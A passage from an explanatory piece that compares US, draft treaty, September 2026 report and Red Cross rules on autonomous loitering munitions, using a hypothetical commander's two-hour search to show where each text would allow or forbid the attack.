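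She must still be able to anticipate and limit the munition's effects. Her critics would say she cannot, because a radar truck may drive to a clinic after the launch. Her lawyers would answer that radar trucks usually stay away from civilians and that she judged the risk on the information she had. The text sets no maximum time or area, so it does not settle the argument. The Red Cross acknowledged in the final week that the measures do not prescribe specific thresholds.

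Suppose the army then changes the munition's software so that it looks for soldiers on foot. The four sets of rules and proposals differ more clearly:

| Text | Search for radar trucks beside the town | Search for soldiers on foot |
|---|---|---|
| American directive | Possible after testing and senior approval | Possible after testing and senior approval |
| December 2025 draft | Probably acceptable | Contrary to the restriction to military objects, if taken literally |
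| September 2026 report | Probably acceptable | No specific ban |
| Red Cross proposals | Forbidden, because civilians are present | Forbidden |

The law of war applies under every text listed, so an indiscriminate attack remains unlawful whichever one a government prefers. The September report would clearly count against a munition that roams the whole town with no time limit and no way to stop it, but existing law already forbids that.

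The agreed words could still require her army to review the munition, understand its limitations and put a responsible person in charge of its use before the launch. If the munition destroyed an ambulance, investigators would have a better chance of finding out who had known about its faults. But to prevent the two-hour search itself, the experts meeting in 2027 and 2028 would have to write a stricter rule, such as a ban on using these weapons where civilians are present or a duty to keep a radio link that lets someone call off the attack.
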